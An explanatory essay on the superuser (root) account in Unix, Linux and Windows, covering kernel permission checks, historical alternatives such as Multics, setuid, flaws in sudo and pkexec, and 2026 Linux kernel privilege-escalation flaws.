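# Root access in operating systems and the cost of replacing it with finer-grained control

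## What is a superuser, and what does it bypass?

A superuser is an account that is exempt from the operating system's ordinary access checks. Administrators use it to install software, repair damaged files, add and remove users, and do other work that affects all users. In the Unix family of operating systems, which began at Bell Labs around 1970 and includes Linux and macOS, the account is usually called root. Every Unix account has a user number, and the superuser is whichever account has number 0, regardless of its name. Windows has a similar account called Administrator.

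The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, performs the checks. A process is a running program. Each process carries the user number of the person who started it and normally passes that number to any process it starts. A process cannot reach the disk or the network card directly. Instead it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program, and the kernel either carries out the request or returns an error.

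Hardware prevents a process from bypassing the kernel. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described the usual arrangement, in which the processor holds a single "privileged state bit". While that bit is off, the hardware blocks any instruction that would change which part of memory the program may use. A user program can change the bit only by switching it on with an instruction that also transfers control to the kernel at a predetermined entry point.

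Like any other process, a process running as root runs with the processor's privileged-mode bit off and has to make system calls. But the kernel allows some calls from root that it would refuse from other processes.

### Opening a file

Suppose Alice, user number 1000, runs a program that tries to read /home/bob/notes.txt. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes what happens. The kernel starts at the top directory, "/" (also called the root directory, a separate use of the word "root"). It looks up "home" there, then "bob" inside "home", then "notes.txt" inside "bob". The process needs search permission on each directory, and without it the kernel stops and returns "Permission denied". The program can therefore fail to read a file even when the file's own permissions let anyone read it.

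Once the kernel has found the file, it checks the file's nine permission bits, which are arranged in three sets of three. One set applies if the process's user number matches the file's owner, another if the process belongs to the file's group, and the last to everyone else. Within each set, the bits stand for reading, writing and executing. The kernel uses only one set, so an owner who has switched off her own read bit cannot read the file even if everyone else can. If the bits allow the requested access, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that the process uses for its later reads and writes. The kernel does not check the permission bits again for those.

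User number 0, called root, skips most of these checks. In 2.11BSD, a version of Unix from Berkeley, two lines in the source file *ufs fio.c* return success immediately if the user number is zero. They come before the code that reads the permission bits, so the bits have no effect for root. A kernel from August 1973 has the same test, in code reproduced in *Early UNIX file permission oddity*, a message on the Unix Heritage Society's mailing list.

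Linux instead runs the ordinary check first and looks for root's override only if that check fails. Viro explained in *make exec_permission(dir) really equivalent to inode_permission(dir, MAY_EXEC)*, a note to other kernel developers, that the override should apply only when the check failed for lack of permission. A disk error goes back to the caller, even if the caller is root. Root also cannot execute a file if all three of its execute bits are off, but root can turn one on, so this rule guards against little besides accidents. After the override, the Linux kernel code for searching directories runs one more check, in whatever security module the machine has loaded. This check is where Linux can enforce mandatory access control, meaning system-wide rules that can bind even root.

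### What else root may do

For sensitive operations other than file access, 2.11BSD has a function named suser, which again compares the user number with zero. If they match, suser sets a flag in the process's accounting record to show that the process used superuser power, and allows the operation. SCO's *The traditional privilege model* (2004), a page from the manual of a commercial Unix, calls privilege under this scheme "all or nothing". Someone who legitimately needs to override one restriction may have to be given the power to override all of them.

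The manual page *capabilities(7)* gives an itemised list of these powers, because Linux has since divided them into named pieces. By default a root process on Linux has them all. Among other things, it may:

- load a module, which is a piece of code that runs inside the kernel itself, with the privileged bit on;
- read and change the memory of any other process, including whatever passwords or encryption keys are there at the time;
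- take on any user number, and so act as Alice without her password;
- change the firewall and the routing tables, and capture traffic that passes the machine's network card;
- switch off the kernel's auditing or change the rules for what it records.

Log files are also files, so root can edit or delete them. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that a thief who breaks into a flimsy filing cabinet damages it, and the owner will notice. But a break-in on a computer usually does no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the stored records of it. Any plan to give people root and review their actions afterwards has this weakness, at least if the records stay on the same machine.

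The power to load kernel code differs from root's other powers because code inside the kernel can remove any check the kernel makes. Unless something beyond root's control prevents it, a person with root can therefore change the rules as well as bypass them. Root's power is limited to the machine, however. Root cannot decrypt a file whose key is somewhere else, or make another computer accept its commands. But if a program on the machine is using the key, root can read it from that program's memory.

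### How Alice changes her password

This broad exemption is harder to contain because ordinary users need a little of it too. The standard example is a password change. In the traditional layout, root owns the password file, everyone may read it, and only root may write to it. (Current Linux systems keep the scrambled passwords in a companion file that ordinary users cannot read, but the logic is the same.) Alice should be able to change her own entry, but if she could edit the whole file, she could also change Bob's password or give herself user number 0.

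The nine bits cannot express this, because they apply to a whole file and her entry is only one line of it. Unix solves this with setuid programs, which run with the powers of the program file's owner, no matter who starts them. Each process has a real user number, which records who started it, and an effective user number, which the kernel normally uses in its checks. The passwd program, which changes passwords, belongs to root and has an extra bit set on its file. When Alice starts it, that bit makes the kernel set the effective number to 0.

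| Step | Real user | Effective user | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's text editor tries to open the password file for writing | Alice | Alice | Refuses: she is not the owner, and others may only read |
| Alice starts passwd | Alice | Alice, then root | Allows it, and changes the effective user because of the setuid bit |
| passwd asks for her old password and compares it with the stored one | Alice | root | Allows the read |
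| passwd writes her new entry | Alice | root | Allows the write, because the effective user is 0 |
| passwd ends and Alice types her next command | Alice | Alice | Applies the ordinary checks, as before |

Only passwd's own code limits it to Alice's entry. The program checks the real user number to determine which entry it may change, but the kernel would let it rewrite every entry in the file or load a kernel module. A mistake in passwd can therefore give Alice control of the whole machine. This is the typical case of privilege escalation, which means gaining powers that the system was designed to withhold.

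Saltzer and Schroeder counted Unix among the few advanced designs of the day in which users could build a "protected subsystem", a set of programs that alone can access certain data and that outsiders can enter only at fixed points. The setuid passwd program and its password file fit that description well. The problem is that root owns them, so a program that needs to write one file gets access to everything else.

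### The access matrix

Computer scientists have a standard picture for comparing arrangements like this one with the alternatives. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, proposed a table with a row for each user (or, more generally, each context in which a program can run) and a column for each object that needs protecting. Each cell lists what that user may do to that object. A small Unix machine might look like this:

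| | Password file | Alice's diary | Bob's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | read, write | nothing |
| Bob | read | nothing | read, write |
| root | read, write | read, write | read, write |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table is wasteful. A system can instead store it by column, keeping with each object a list of who may use it, called an access control list. The nine permission bits are a compressed version of this list, with room for just three entries. A system can also store the table by row, so that each program holds a collection of capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability in their glossary as an unforgeable ticket, and presenting it is enough to prove that the holder may use the object it names. Linux also uses the word "capabilities" for its named pieces of root's power, but these are not tickets of this kind.

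On a traditional Unix system, root's row of the access matrix isn't stored in any list. It comes from kernel code that checks whether the user ID is zero. Lampson left open whether an object's owner should be able to revoke other users' access to it. Unix lets owners revoke anyone's access except root's, because root has no entry to remove.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that storing permissions by row and storing them by column are not equivalent, because the matrix is a snapshot and leaves out how permissions change. A list attached to a file has to name the parties it admits, and names are hard to keep up to date for processes that start and stop every second. So systems built on lists name user accounts, which are few and stable, and treat all of a person's programs alike. Capability systems can treat each running program as a separate party. The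 argument seems right about how people have actually built these systems, though the paper concedes that nothing in the matrix itself requires lists to be so coarse.

Their paper also calls the result of this coarseness ambient authority, meaning "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a Unix program asks to open a file, it gives the file's name but no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. A game that Alice downloads and runs can therefore read her diary, even though it doesn't need to, and if an administrator runs the same game as root, it can read every user's diary.

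This affects how much software has to be correct. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines the base as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" means that people have to rely on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. On a traditional Unix machine, the base includes the processor, the kernel and every program that runs as root, since a fault in such a program can undo the protection as thoroughly as a fault in the kernel.

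### The principles of 1975

The usual objection to root is that it violates the principle of least privilege. Saltzer (1973) credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a memo about a time-sharing system at MIT. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, in the version people still cite, that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that the rule limits the damage from an accident or an error and reduces the number of programs that someone must audit when a question of misuse comes up. The passwd program clearly breaks the rule, because it only needs to write to one or two files but has access to the whole machine.

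Least privilege was one of eight principles in the paper, and root does badly on some of the others. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Root's requests do pass through the kernel, but most of them are certain to be allowed. (Unix bends this rule for everyone, since a file descriptor keeps working after the owner tightens the permissions, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about such remembered checks.) Separation of privilege favours locks that need two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to open them, whereas root access alone is enough to open everything.

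Root does better on two other principles. Economy of mechanism means keeping a design small enough to inspect line by line, and it is hard to think of a smaller test than comparing a user ID with zero. The design is less simple than it looks, because the test pushes complexity into all the programs that run as root, and those need inspecting too. Still, anything that replaces the test will add code to the kernel, and that code can have faults. Psychological acceptability means that people find the protection easy enough to apply correctly as a matter of routine. Root has an advantage here, since anyone can understand an account that may do everything.

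Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so they gave no formula for trading one against another. In his memo, Saltzer wrote that he had so far found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with what Multics was supposed to do, and he attributed most violations to short-term programming convenience. This was an informal judgement about a single system, and it tells us little about the labour involved. To give each program only the privileges it needs, somebody has to find out what those are and write them down in a form the machine can enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in their 1975 paper that people who must translate their idea of protection into a radically different specification language will make errors.

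## How did one all-powerful account become the default?

Before Unix existed, designers of time-sharing systems had tried dividing an administrator's powers. These systems let many people at separate terminals use one computer at once. One of the earliest was the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which MIT first demonstrated in 1961.

In August 1965, Saltzer and Fenichel, two members of the CTSS staff, proposed in *System Programming Security Measures* (1965) that system programmers hold several separate permissions. One would cover the files that contained the shared commands. Another would let a programmer alter the supervisor, the CTSS counterpart of a kernel, while it was in memory, but only when a particular key on the machine was down. Reading other people's private files would require a further privilege, limited to certain commands, certain dump programs and users who held it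 individually. One aim was to ensure that an intruder usually couldn't tamper with the system using just one system programmer's password.

Saltzer and Fenichel's memo proposed that one programmer own all the critical system files, so a good deal still depended on that person. Otherwise, they relied on colleagues to watch for unauthorised "midnight" changes, for instance by checking whether a rebuilt routine had grown by the expected amount. Because the memo was a proposal, it is better evidence of what the staff thought feasible than of what they did every day.

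### Multics

Multics, the successor to CTSS, was a joint project of MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs. Its designers made controlled sharing of information a goal from the first specifications and had the hardware modified to support it. Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* describes the system as of summer 1973.

Each file had an access control list of any length. Each entry named a person, a project and a private compartment, though compartments only partly worked by then. An asterisk meant "anyone". The entry "\*.Inventory.\*" with the letters "rw" let everyone on the Inventory project read and write the file. A more specific entry for a project member named Smith could deny him access, because the system sorted specific names to the top and used the first entry that matched.

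Multics also divided running code into rings, numbered from 0 to 7, with the most powerful code in ring 0. Code in one ring could use memory belonging to its own ring or to higher-numbered ones. To reach a lower-numbered ring, it had to call one of a few fixed entry points, known as gates. The hardware checked every memory reference against these rules. Users could build their own protected subsystems this way without special privilege.

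Multics used the same access lists to control administrative power. An operator could shut the system down if his name was on the access list for that operation. The backup program ran under its own identity and could copy a file only if that identity was on the file's list. New files normally had this entry by default, but an owner could remove it. So Multics could make backups without exempting any account from the checks.

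In Multics, anyone who could modify a directory could also change the access lists of everything in it, so whoever controlled the top directory could still grant himself access to any file below. Saltzer argued that this only recognised "an authority hierarchy which already existed", and he suggested logging such changes or requiring a committee's consent. Unlike root, which can read a file without changing its permissions, the Multics administrator had to add himself to an access list, where the file's owner might see the entry.

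Finer control in Multics required a large amount of highly protected code. Of the system's roughly 2,000 program modules, some 400 were in the most protected area, where a mistake could defeat the whole protection scheme. At Saltzer's rough average of 200 lines each, that is about 80,000 lines, too many and too intricate to audit line by line. He gave three reasons for the size. The first version had simulated the rings in software, so designers assumed that calls between rings were slow and put functions inside the protected area to avoid them. The team had also been in a hurry, and it had sometimes protected a whole subsystem because nobody had worked out which parts needed protecting. He thought better hardware and some restructuring might shrink the area by as much as a factor of ten.

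The controls also made work for users. Someone creating a file had to consider who could use it and how, whether the backup and printing programs could read it, and whether permissions on the directories above would interfere with the access they intended. Defaults hid most of these choices but did not help people with unusual needs. The designers had already removed one feature, a common access list for a whole directory, because a single change to it could affect each file differently. They had also shelved a plan to let owners attach a program that would run before each access was granted. The plan would have needed "an astonishing amount of supporting mechanism".

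### TENEX and its wheels

Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research firm in Massachusetts, took a more modest approach around 1970 with TENEX, a time-sharing system for the PDP-10 computer. The firm's engineers had six months to put it into service once the hardware worked. Bobrow, Burchfiel and colleagues listed cooperation among users as a goal alongside protection in *TENEX, A Paged Time Sharing System for the PDP-10*.

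Privileged users of TENEX were called "wheels", from the slang "big wheel" for an important person. A wheel logged in under his own name, and his account carried a marker that the system checked before performing certain operations. In TOPS-20, the commercial system that grew out of TENEX, a separate "operator" marker also allowed some of those operations. The wheel privilege was very broad, but it belonged to identifiable people rather than to an account with a shared password. BSD later borrowed the word for the group of users who may become root.

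### The super-user in early Unix

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie of Bell Labs worked on Multics until the company left the project in 1969. They then began Unix on a much smaller machine. Collinson (1998) explained in *Resource Access*, a magazine column on Unix, that Thompson and Ritchie kept the idea of protection rings but reduced it to two layers, one for the kernel and one for everything else.

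Unix had a super-user by the time of its first manual, dated November 3, 1971. In the *UNIX Programmer's Manual*, Thompson and Ritchie (1971) wrote that the super-user "has all sorts of marvelous powers". A user gained these powers by typing "su" and a password. Only the super-user could set the clock, change a process's user number, alter the recorded date of a file or use the system call that created a directory. Ordinary users therefore needed a setuid program to make a directory.

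Any user could still perform other dangerous operations, such as attaching a removable disk to the file system or restarting the machine. The restart command was in an out-of-the-way directory "to lessen the probability of its being invoked by accident or from curiosity". Thompson and Ritchie listed both gaps under "bugs" and remarked that the calls for attaching and detaching disks should be restricted to the super-user.

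The intended audience was small. Each command had an "owner" to consult in case of trouble, normally whoever had changed it last, and the manual's key to owners' initials lists four names. Files had permission bits for the owner and for everyone else, but not for groups. McIlroy (2019), a member of the original team, recalled in the message *Who's behind the UNIX filesystem permission* that group permissions came later, out of "the ferment of daily talk in the Unix lab".

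By October 1973 the wording was a little more cautious. The manual page *SU(VIII)* (1973) described the powers as "marvelous (and correspondingly dangerous)", and the command prompt changed to "#" to remind the super-user of his responsibilities.

*The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, a paper by Ritchie and Thompson, was the first published account of Unix, a general-purpose system for many users. Its section on protection noted that the super-user's exemption from the protection rules was useful because, for example, it let programs dump and reload the whole file system. Multics handled backups by giving the backup program an ordinary identity and an entry on each file's access list. The Unix exemption needed no such entries, so a backup could not fail because a file's owner had removed one.

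### The setuid patent

Ritchie applied for a patent on the setuid mechanism in July 1973 and received it in January 1979. *Protection of Data File Contents* (Ritchie, 1979) uses the example of a file that records how much computer time each person has used. Users should be able to see only their own figures, so the file's owner supplies a setuid program that returns only the record of the person who started it.

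The owner in this example is an accounting user, not root. The first use of setuid at Bell Labs, which McIlroy remembered as looking after a game called Moo, didn't need root either. Setuid could have been used to keep power away from root, with separate accounts for accounting, mail and printing. But it worked just as well for programs that belonged to root, such as passwd.

The patent also contains the most direct statement of why early Unix did without access lists. Ritchie cited a 1969 design by Lampson that solved the access problem "in a general way", but he thought its complexity had kept it from wide acceptance. He presented his own invention as an improvement to "the simpler schemes which are in wide use". A patent applicant has reason to make the alternatives look unwieldy, but Saltzer, who admired Multics, gave some support to the complaint in his account of the system, written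 the same summer.

### Ritchie's own verdict

*On the Security of UNIX* (Ritchie, 1977) states that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind". *Notes on "On the Security of UNIX" by D. M. Ritchie* (Lettieri, 2023) dates the first version of the paper to the 1975 manual. Ritchie called the super-user "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme". He admitted that Unix software had traditionally created files that anyone could read and change, and he printed a four-line program that could stop the system by creating directories until the disk ran out of room. He wrote that such trouble had been rare in practice, but that "we have not been faced with malicious users".

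Ritchie went on to show how an ordinary user could become super-user. An earlier version of the mail command was setuid and belonged to root, so that it could deliver a message into a directory its recipient had closed to others. It delivered by adding the message to a file called ".mail". The attack took three steps:

1. Write a message consisting of one line in the format of the password file, describing a new login with the super-user's powers.
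2. In a directory that anyone may write to, make a link called ".mail" that leads to the real password file.
3. Mail the message to that directory. The mail program, running as root, adds the line to the password file.

The attacker could then log in, erase the evidence and do as he pleased. A user could also prepare a removable disk elsewhere, with a copy of su that required no password, and attach it. This worked because Unix accepted whatever file ownership was recorded on the disk.

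The only easy remedy Ritchie saw for the disk problem was to forbid ordinary users to attach disks, as the 1971 manual had recommended. Later versions of Unix did so. This closed the hole but gave root another exclusive power, so any program that attached disks for ordinary users had to run as root. Lettieri considers the problem worse today than when Ritchie described it, because root has since acquired a "bewildering set of capabilities" that go far beyond skipping file checks.

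### The name

None of these documents explains why the account is called root. The su page of 1971 mentions only the super-user, but by October 1973, su asked for the password of the entry "root" in the password file. *What is the origin of the root account?* (Cosell, 2013), part of a discussion among internet pioneers, replies to a colleague who had found the sentence "The root is the super-user" in the setup guide for the Sixth Edition of Unix. Cosell checked the 1978 version of the Ritchie and Thompson paper and found a root directory and a superuser, but no user called root.

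In the same discussion, *What is the origin of the root account?*, Nerenberg (2013) pointed out that the name was only a convention in the password file, which the kernel never read. A common and plausible guess is that the account was named after the root directory.

### How the model spread

Bell Labs distributed Unix as source code. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept its parent company, AT&T, out of the computer business, so AT&T licensed Unix to universities cheaply and with little support. According to Cottrell, in *Substitute-User or Super-User?*, the preface to the Fifth Edition manual gave the number of installations as "above 50". By then Thompson and Ritchie had rewritten the kernel in C, which compilers could translate for different machines. When Ritchie looked back on the system in *The UNIX Time-sharing System* in 1978, it also ran on the Interdata 8/32, whose design was quite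 different from the PDP-11's.

Anyone who moved the code to a new machine also moved its test for user number 0. According to the *su(1)* page of the UNIX Programmer's Manual for the Seventh Edition (1979), su assumes "root" if no other user is named. The same wording appears in the UNIX Programmer's Manual supplied by UniSoft, which adapted Unix for other manufacturers' machines. BSD, the improved Unix that the University of California at Berkeley distributed from 1978, also kept the super-user.

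Linux adopted Unix's all-powerful account without using Unix code. When Linus Torvalds began writing a new kernel in 1991, he followed the Unix system calls so that existing Unix programs would run on it. Those programs were written for a system in which user 0 could do everything, so Linux gave user 0 the same power.

The users of these systems changed more than the design did. Bishop (2009) writes in *Reflections on UNIX Vulnerabilities* that Unix came from "a friendly, collaborative environment" and later moved into less friendly ones, including businesses, public infrastructure and homes.

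### Windows

Microsoft's home systems reached a similar default by starting with few restrictions. MS-DOS let any program write over the operating system's own memory. It had a read-only marker for files, which Collinson credits with preventing some accidental deletions, but any program could remove the marker. Windows 95 and its home successors grew out of MS-DOS. They could ask for a name and password at startup, but users could dismiss the request. Files had no owners, so everyone who used such a machine had roughly the powers of root.

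Windows NT, which Microsoft released for business use in 1993, was a separate design with access control lists and named privileges, such as the right to back up files or change the clock. Windows XP brought this kernel to home computers in 2001, but the accounts people created during setup were administrators by default. Microsoft later tightened this default. Much of the software people already had was written for Windows 95 and stored its settings in places that only an administrator could now change, so some of it failed under a limited account.

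### Simplicity, trust and compatibility

Simplicity explains a good part of the Unix design. A small group with a small computer could not have rebuilt the Multics protection system, and checking whether a user's number was zero took almost no effort. But simplicity explains the missing access lists better than it explains the single all-powerful account. The CTSS staff had proposed separate privileges in 1965 without any of the Multics machinery, and a few extra bits per user would have been enough to let someone set the clock without letting them read everyone's files. But someone would have had to decide which powers belonged together, and decide again whenever the kernel gained a new operation.

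It is well documented that the first users trusted one another, and it is hard to explain otherwise why anyone could restart the machine. The designers had still thought about misuse. The 1971 manual forbids changing the owner of a setuid file, because a user could otherwise create "Trojan Horses able to misuse other's files". They also knew of the stronger designs, having worked on one. Trust seems to have made a known weakness tolerable, but it cannot explain why the weakness survived in universities full of inquisitive students, whose administrators had Ritchie's warning and, in many cases, the source code.

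Compatibility is the better explanation for that later period. Windows XP is the clearest case, because its kernel already had finer controls and the default account still bypassed most of them. The Unix evidence is less direct, because an administrator may have kept root either to avoid breaking programs or for convenience, and outside observers can't tell which. Formal standards did not require an all-powerful account. The POSIX standard of 1988, which defined a common Unix interface, referred only to "appropriate privileges" and let each system define them.

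Unix vendors did change the protection system where they could do so without disrupting existing software. When guessing attacks on scrambled passwords became practical, they moved the passwords to a separate file. Lettieri notes that they left the old password file readable by everyone because commands such as ls, which lists files, used it to turn user numbers into names. Root was harder to replace without disrupting software because many programs themselves check whether they are running as user 0 and stop if they are not.

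## How do ordinary programs end up with root's power?

An attacker who can run an ordinary program on a machine can reach root in two ways. The first is to exploit a bug or careless setting in a program that legitimately runs as root, such as passwd, and make it do something its developers never intended. Ritchie's attack on the mail command worked this way. The second is to exploit the kernel, where a single mistake can give full control to a process that started with no privilege. Taking powers away from privileged programs limits the damage a bug in one of them can do, but it does not help if the flaw is in the kernel itself.

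### Giving up root

A careful setuid program gives up root's power once it no longer needs it, so that an attacker who takes it over later gains little. This involves a third user number. Besides its real and effective numbers, each process has a saved number, which holds an earlier identity that the process may return to. Chen, Wagner and Dean (2002), in *Setuid Demystified*, distinguished between dropping privilege temporarily and dropping it permanently. For a root-owned setuid program that Alice starts, the numbers should change like this:

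| State of the program | Real | Effective | Saved | Can it act as root again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just started | Alice | root | root | It already can |
| After a temporary drop | Alice | Alice | root | Yes |
| After a permanent drop | Alice | Alice | Alice | No |

Early Unix had no saved number, so a program could not temporarily give up root and then regain it. The two main branches of Unix, System V and BSD, fixed this differently, and the POSIX standard accommodated both. As a result, the standard system call for changing identity, also named setuid, behaved differently across systems. On Linux and Solaris, it changed all three numbers if the effective number was 0, and otherwise only the effective one. On FreeBSD, it always changed all three. On Linux and Solaris, the call returned the same success code whether it changed all three numbers or only one, so a program could not tell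 from the result whether it could still regain root.

Chen and his colleagues first tried to work out the rules by reading kernel source code, but found this slow and error-prone. They then wrote a program that put a process into each possible combination of user numbers, tried every identity-changing call and recorded what the kernel did. The kernel treats all ordinary users alike, so they needed to test only root and one ordinary user, which gave eight combinations. The results exposed errors in the manual pages of Red Hat Linux and FreeBSD, as well as a Linux bug that could leave a process with root's access to files after it had removed root from all three numbers.

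The mail program sendmail is an example of the harm such confusion can do. Version 8.10.1 ran as root and called setuid to drop root permanently before doing anything risky for a user. By then Linux had begun dividing root's powers into named pieces in order to limit them, and one piece governed changes of user number. A kernel bug allowed a process to lose that piece while its effective number was still 0. In that state, sendmail's call changed only the effective number but reported success, so an attacker who later took over the program could become root again.

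Sendmail's developers later stopped running this part of the program as root. From version 8.12.0, it ran with the privileges of a special group that could write to the queue of outgoing mail. It tried to drop the group's privileges with the same kind of call as before, but that call worked fully only for a process whose effective user number was 0. Sendmail's no longer was, so the drop failed again. An attacker could now regain only the group's access to the mail queue, which is a good argument for least privilege even when programmers make mistakes.

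Six years after *Setuid Demystified*, Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner looked for a new example of a program that changes its identity incorrectly. *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* reports that they found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim. A single case doesn't show how common such flaws are, and this one exposed mail rather than root access. They wrote a safer routine that checks the resulting identity and by default stops the program if the identity is wrong, but they advised developers not to rely on it until other people had reviewed it carefully.

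### su, sudo and pkexec

Some privileged programs exist to hand out root's power, so a mistake in them can be more useful to an attacker. The oldest is su, which switches to another account if the user knows its password. Ron, a novice system programmer at Johns Hopkins University in 1979, recalled on the Unix Heritage Society's mailing list that su used to give the user a root shell if it could not open the password file. The reasoning was that something must be badly wrong with the machine, but users learned to cause the failure on purpose. Johns Hopkins had fixed the flaw before Ron arrived, but he used it on other systems.

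Other setuid programs caused damage there without any attacker. Many people at Johns Hopkins had their own removable disks, so someone had made the mount command, which attaches disks, run as root for everyone. One user who did not want to see the command's output closed the channel it printed to, so it wrote its messages onto the disk, over the record describing the file system. Ron spent an evening testing other setuid programs for the same fault. The next day he learned that the password-changing program had written his user name over root's entry in the accounting file. A setuid program inherits much of its state, such as which channels are open, from whoever starts it, and its author has to anticipate what that state might be.

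The sudo command, which dates from about 1980, is more selective than su. An administrator writes rules in a file called sudoers that let particular people run particular commands as root, using their own passwords rather than root's. Mirch (2025) noted in *Vulnerability advisory* that administrators commonly use sudo to implement least privilege. But sudo itself has to run as root, and by default anyone may start it, so a bug in sudo can give root to people the rules don't cover.

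This happened in January 2021, when the security company Qualys reported a memory error that had been in sudo since 2011. Any local user could exploit it, and the sudo project confirmed in *Buffer overflow in command line unescaping* that the attacker needed neither a password nor an entry in sudoers. Edge (2021), in *A major vulnerability in Sudo*, called it a typical C programming error and blamed some complacency for its long survival. He also relayed the complaint that sudo is far more complex than it should be. Smaller, safer replacements exist, but Edge pointed out that a new code base would also need a lot of scrutiny.

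A year later Qualys disclosed a flaw in pkexec, a program with a similar purpose that is part of the Polkit package. According to *A new Polkit vulnerability* (Corbet, 2022), the flaw affected every version since the first, in May 2009, and let any user become root on default installations of Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and CentOS.

The 2025 flaw in sudo came from a feature that few people seem to have used. The feature let an authorised user run a command with a different directory treated as the top of the file system. In *CVE-2025-32463*, Miller (2025), who maintains sudo, traced the flaw to a change in version 1.9.14, released in 2023. The change made sudo start using the user's chosen directory before it had finished checking whether the rules allowed the request. As a result, even people with no entry in sudoers could become root. Miller reversed the change and announced that he would remove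 the feature. In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. SecurityWeek had seen no earlier reports of attacks, although exploit code had been public since July.

### Settings that amount to root

Administrators can also give users root's power without any bug being involved. A sudo rule that lets a user run every command as root gives that user all of root's power. A rule that allows only a text editor may do the same, because many editors can start other programs, and an editor running as root starts them as root. A user who can change a script that root runs every night can also run any command as root, but has to wait for the script's next run.

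Container services can also give users root's power, though less obviously. A container is a group of processes that have their own view of the files and the network but share the host's kernel. Docker, a widely used service for starting containers, normally runs as root. A user who is allowed to send it unrestricted commands can start a container that includes the host's own files, and so can read or change anything on the machine. None of these users has user number 0, so an audit that looks only for that number will miss them. A software update won't help either, because the programs are working as the administrator configured them.

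### The Linux kernel flaws of 2026

A bug in the kernel can let an ordinary user become root even if every privileged program on the machine has no bugs. The attacker must usually be able to run code on the machine already, either through an account or by taking over a program reachable over the network. Several such flaws became public in the spring and summer of 2026.

Copy Fail was a logic error in the kernel's cryptographic code, introduced by a 2017 change meant to make the code faster. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, wrote that the error gave root on essentially all Linux distributions shipped since then. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori reported it to the kernel's security team on March 23. trackr.live's *CVE-2026-31431 “Copy Fail”* credits the company's code-analysis tool, Xint Code, with helping him, and Antiy's *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*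 describes the discovery as joint work by a person and an AI system.

The kernel developers committed a fix on April 1, and Theori disclosed the flaw on April 29. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), working exploit code was public within a day and there were already reports of attacks. On May 1, CISA listed the flaw as exploited (Coopersmith, *CVE-2026-31431*, 2026).

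Dirty Frag combined two flaws, one in code for encrypted network traffic and the other in code for a distributed file system that few machines use. Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities* attributes it to human researchers who were following up Copy Fail. It is unclear whether attackers have used Dirty Frag. Techzine reports that they have, but gives no details, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* marks it as not exploited. Dirty Frag's discoverer had to publish early because someone else had worked out the flaw from the fix. Linux developers work in public, so a fix can point attackers to the flaw before most machines have installed it.

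GhostLock, an older flaw, had been in the kernel since 2011, in code that helps programs take turns using shared data. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, reported that VEGA, an AI tool from the company Nebula Security, found it after years of manual review had missed it. In the company's tests, an ordinary user became root in about five seconds, and the attack worked 97% of the time. The flaw also let a program inside a container take over the host. Whittaker mentioned no attacks outside these tests.

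The Wisconsin tracker has nine entries from May to July 2026, though GhostLock is not among them. All nine had public exploit code and a patch. The tracker marks two of them, Copy Fail and a July flaw called Bad Epoll, as used in attacks.

### A triage of 481 flaws

Most kernel flaws are much less useful to an attacker. In July 2026 Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ, used Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel flaws published so far that month. Alsawaf reported in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026) that none required an emergency patch on machines in general.

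The models worked in stages, with the cheaper ones going first:

1. A first screening, based on the published descriptions, set aside 214 flaws.
2. A reading of the code changes that fixed the other 267 removed 204 more.
3. A closer study of the source code removed 36 of the remaining 63.
4. A further pass tried to refute the 27 findings that were left.

Nine flaws were judged serious, but only for particular set-ups. One could let a customer renting a virtual machine with a certain kind of AMD memory encryption break out and become root on the host. Others affected machines with an old Intel network card in an unusual mode, or machines that read files from an untrusted server. The triage cost about $192. Alsawaf warned that a single pass by a model is unreliable, and later checks overturned two findings that an earlier stage had rated as routes to root.

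Those checks protected mainly against false alarms. The refutation pass reviewed the findings that survived the first screening, so a dangerous flaw wrongly dismissed in that screening was less likely to be checked again. Some dismissals also depended on machines being updated promptly. The list sets aside Januscape, a flaw in the code that runs virtual machines, as real but already fixed, but the fix protects only machines that have installed it. The Wisconsin tracker includes Januscape with public exploit code.

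Administrators can leave most kernel flaws to the normal update cycle, but they have trouble telling which ones need fixing sooner. Alsawaf cited Copy Fail, which had an official severity score of 7.8 out of 10, as an example of how little these scores help identify the flaws that matter in practice.

### Where dividing root's power helps

If passwd could write only to the password files, a bug in it would no longer let an attacker load code into the kernel directly. The bug could still be serious, because those files control who can log in as root. Similar limits would help most other privileged programs more, but they would help sudo least, because it has to grant whatever powers the administrator has listed. The kernel enforces all of these limits, including the mandatory rules that apply even to root, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore them.

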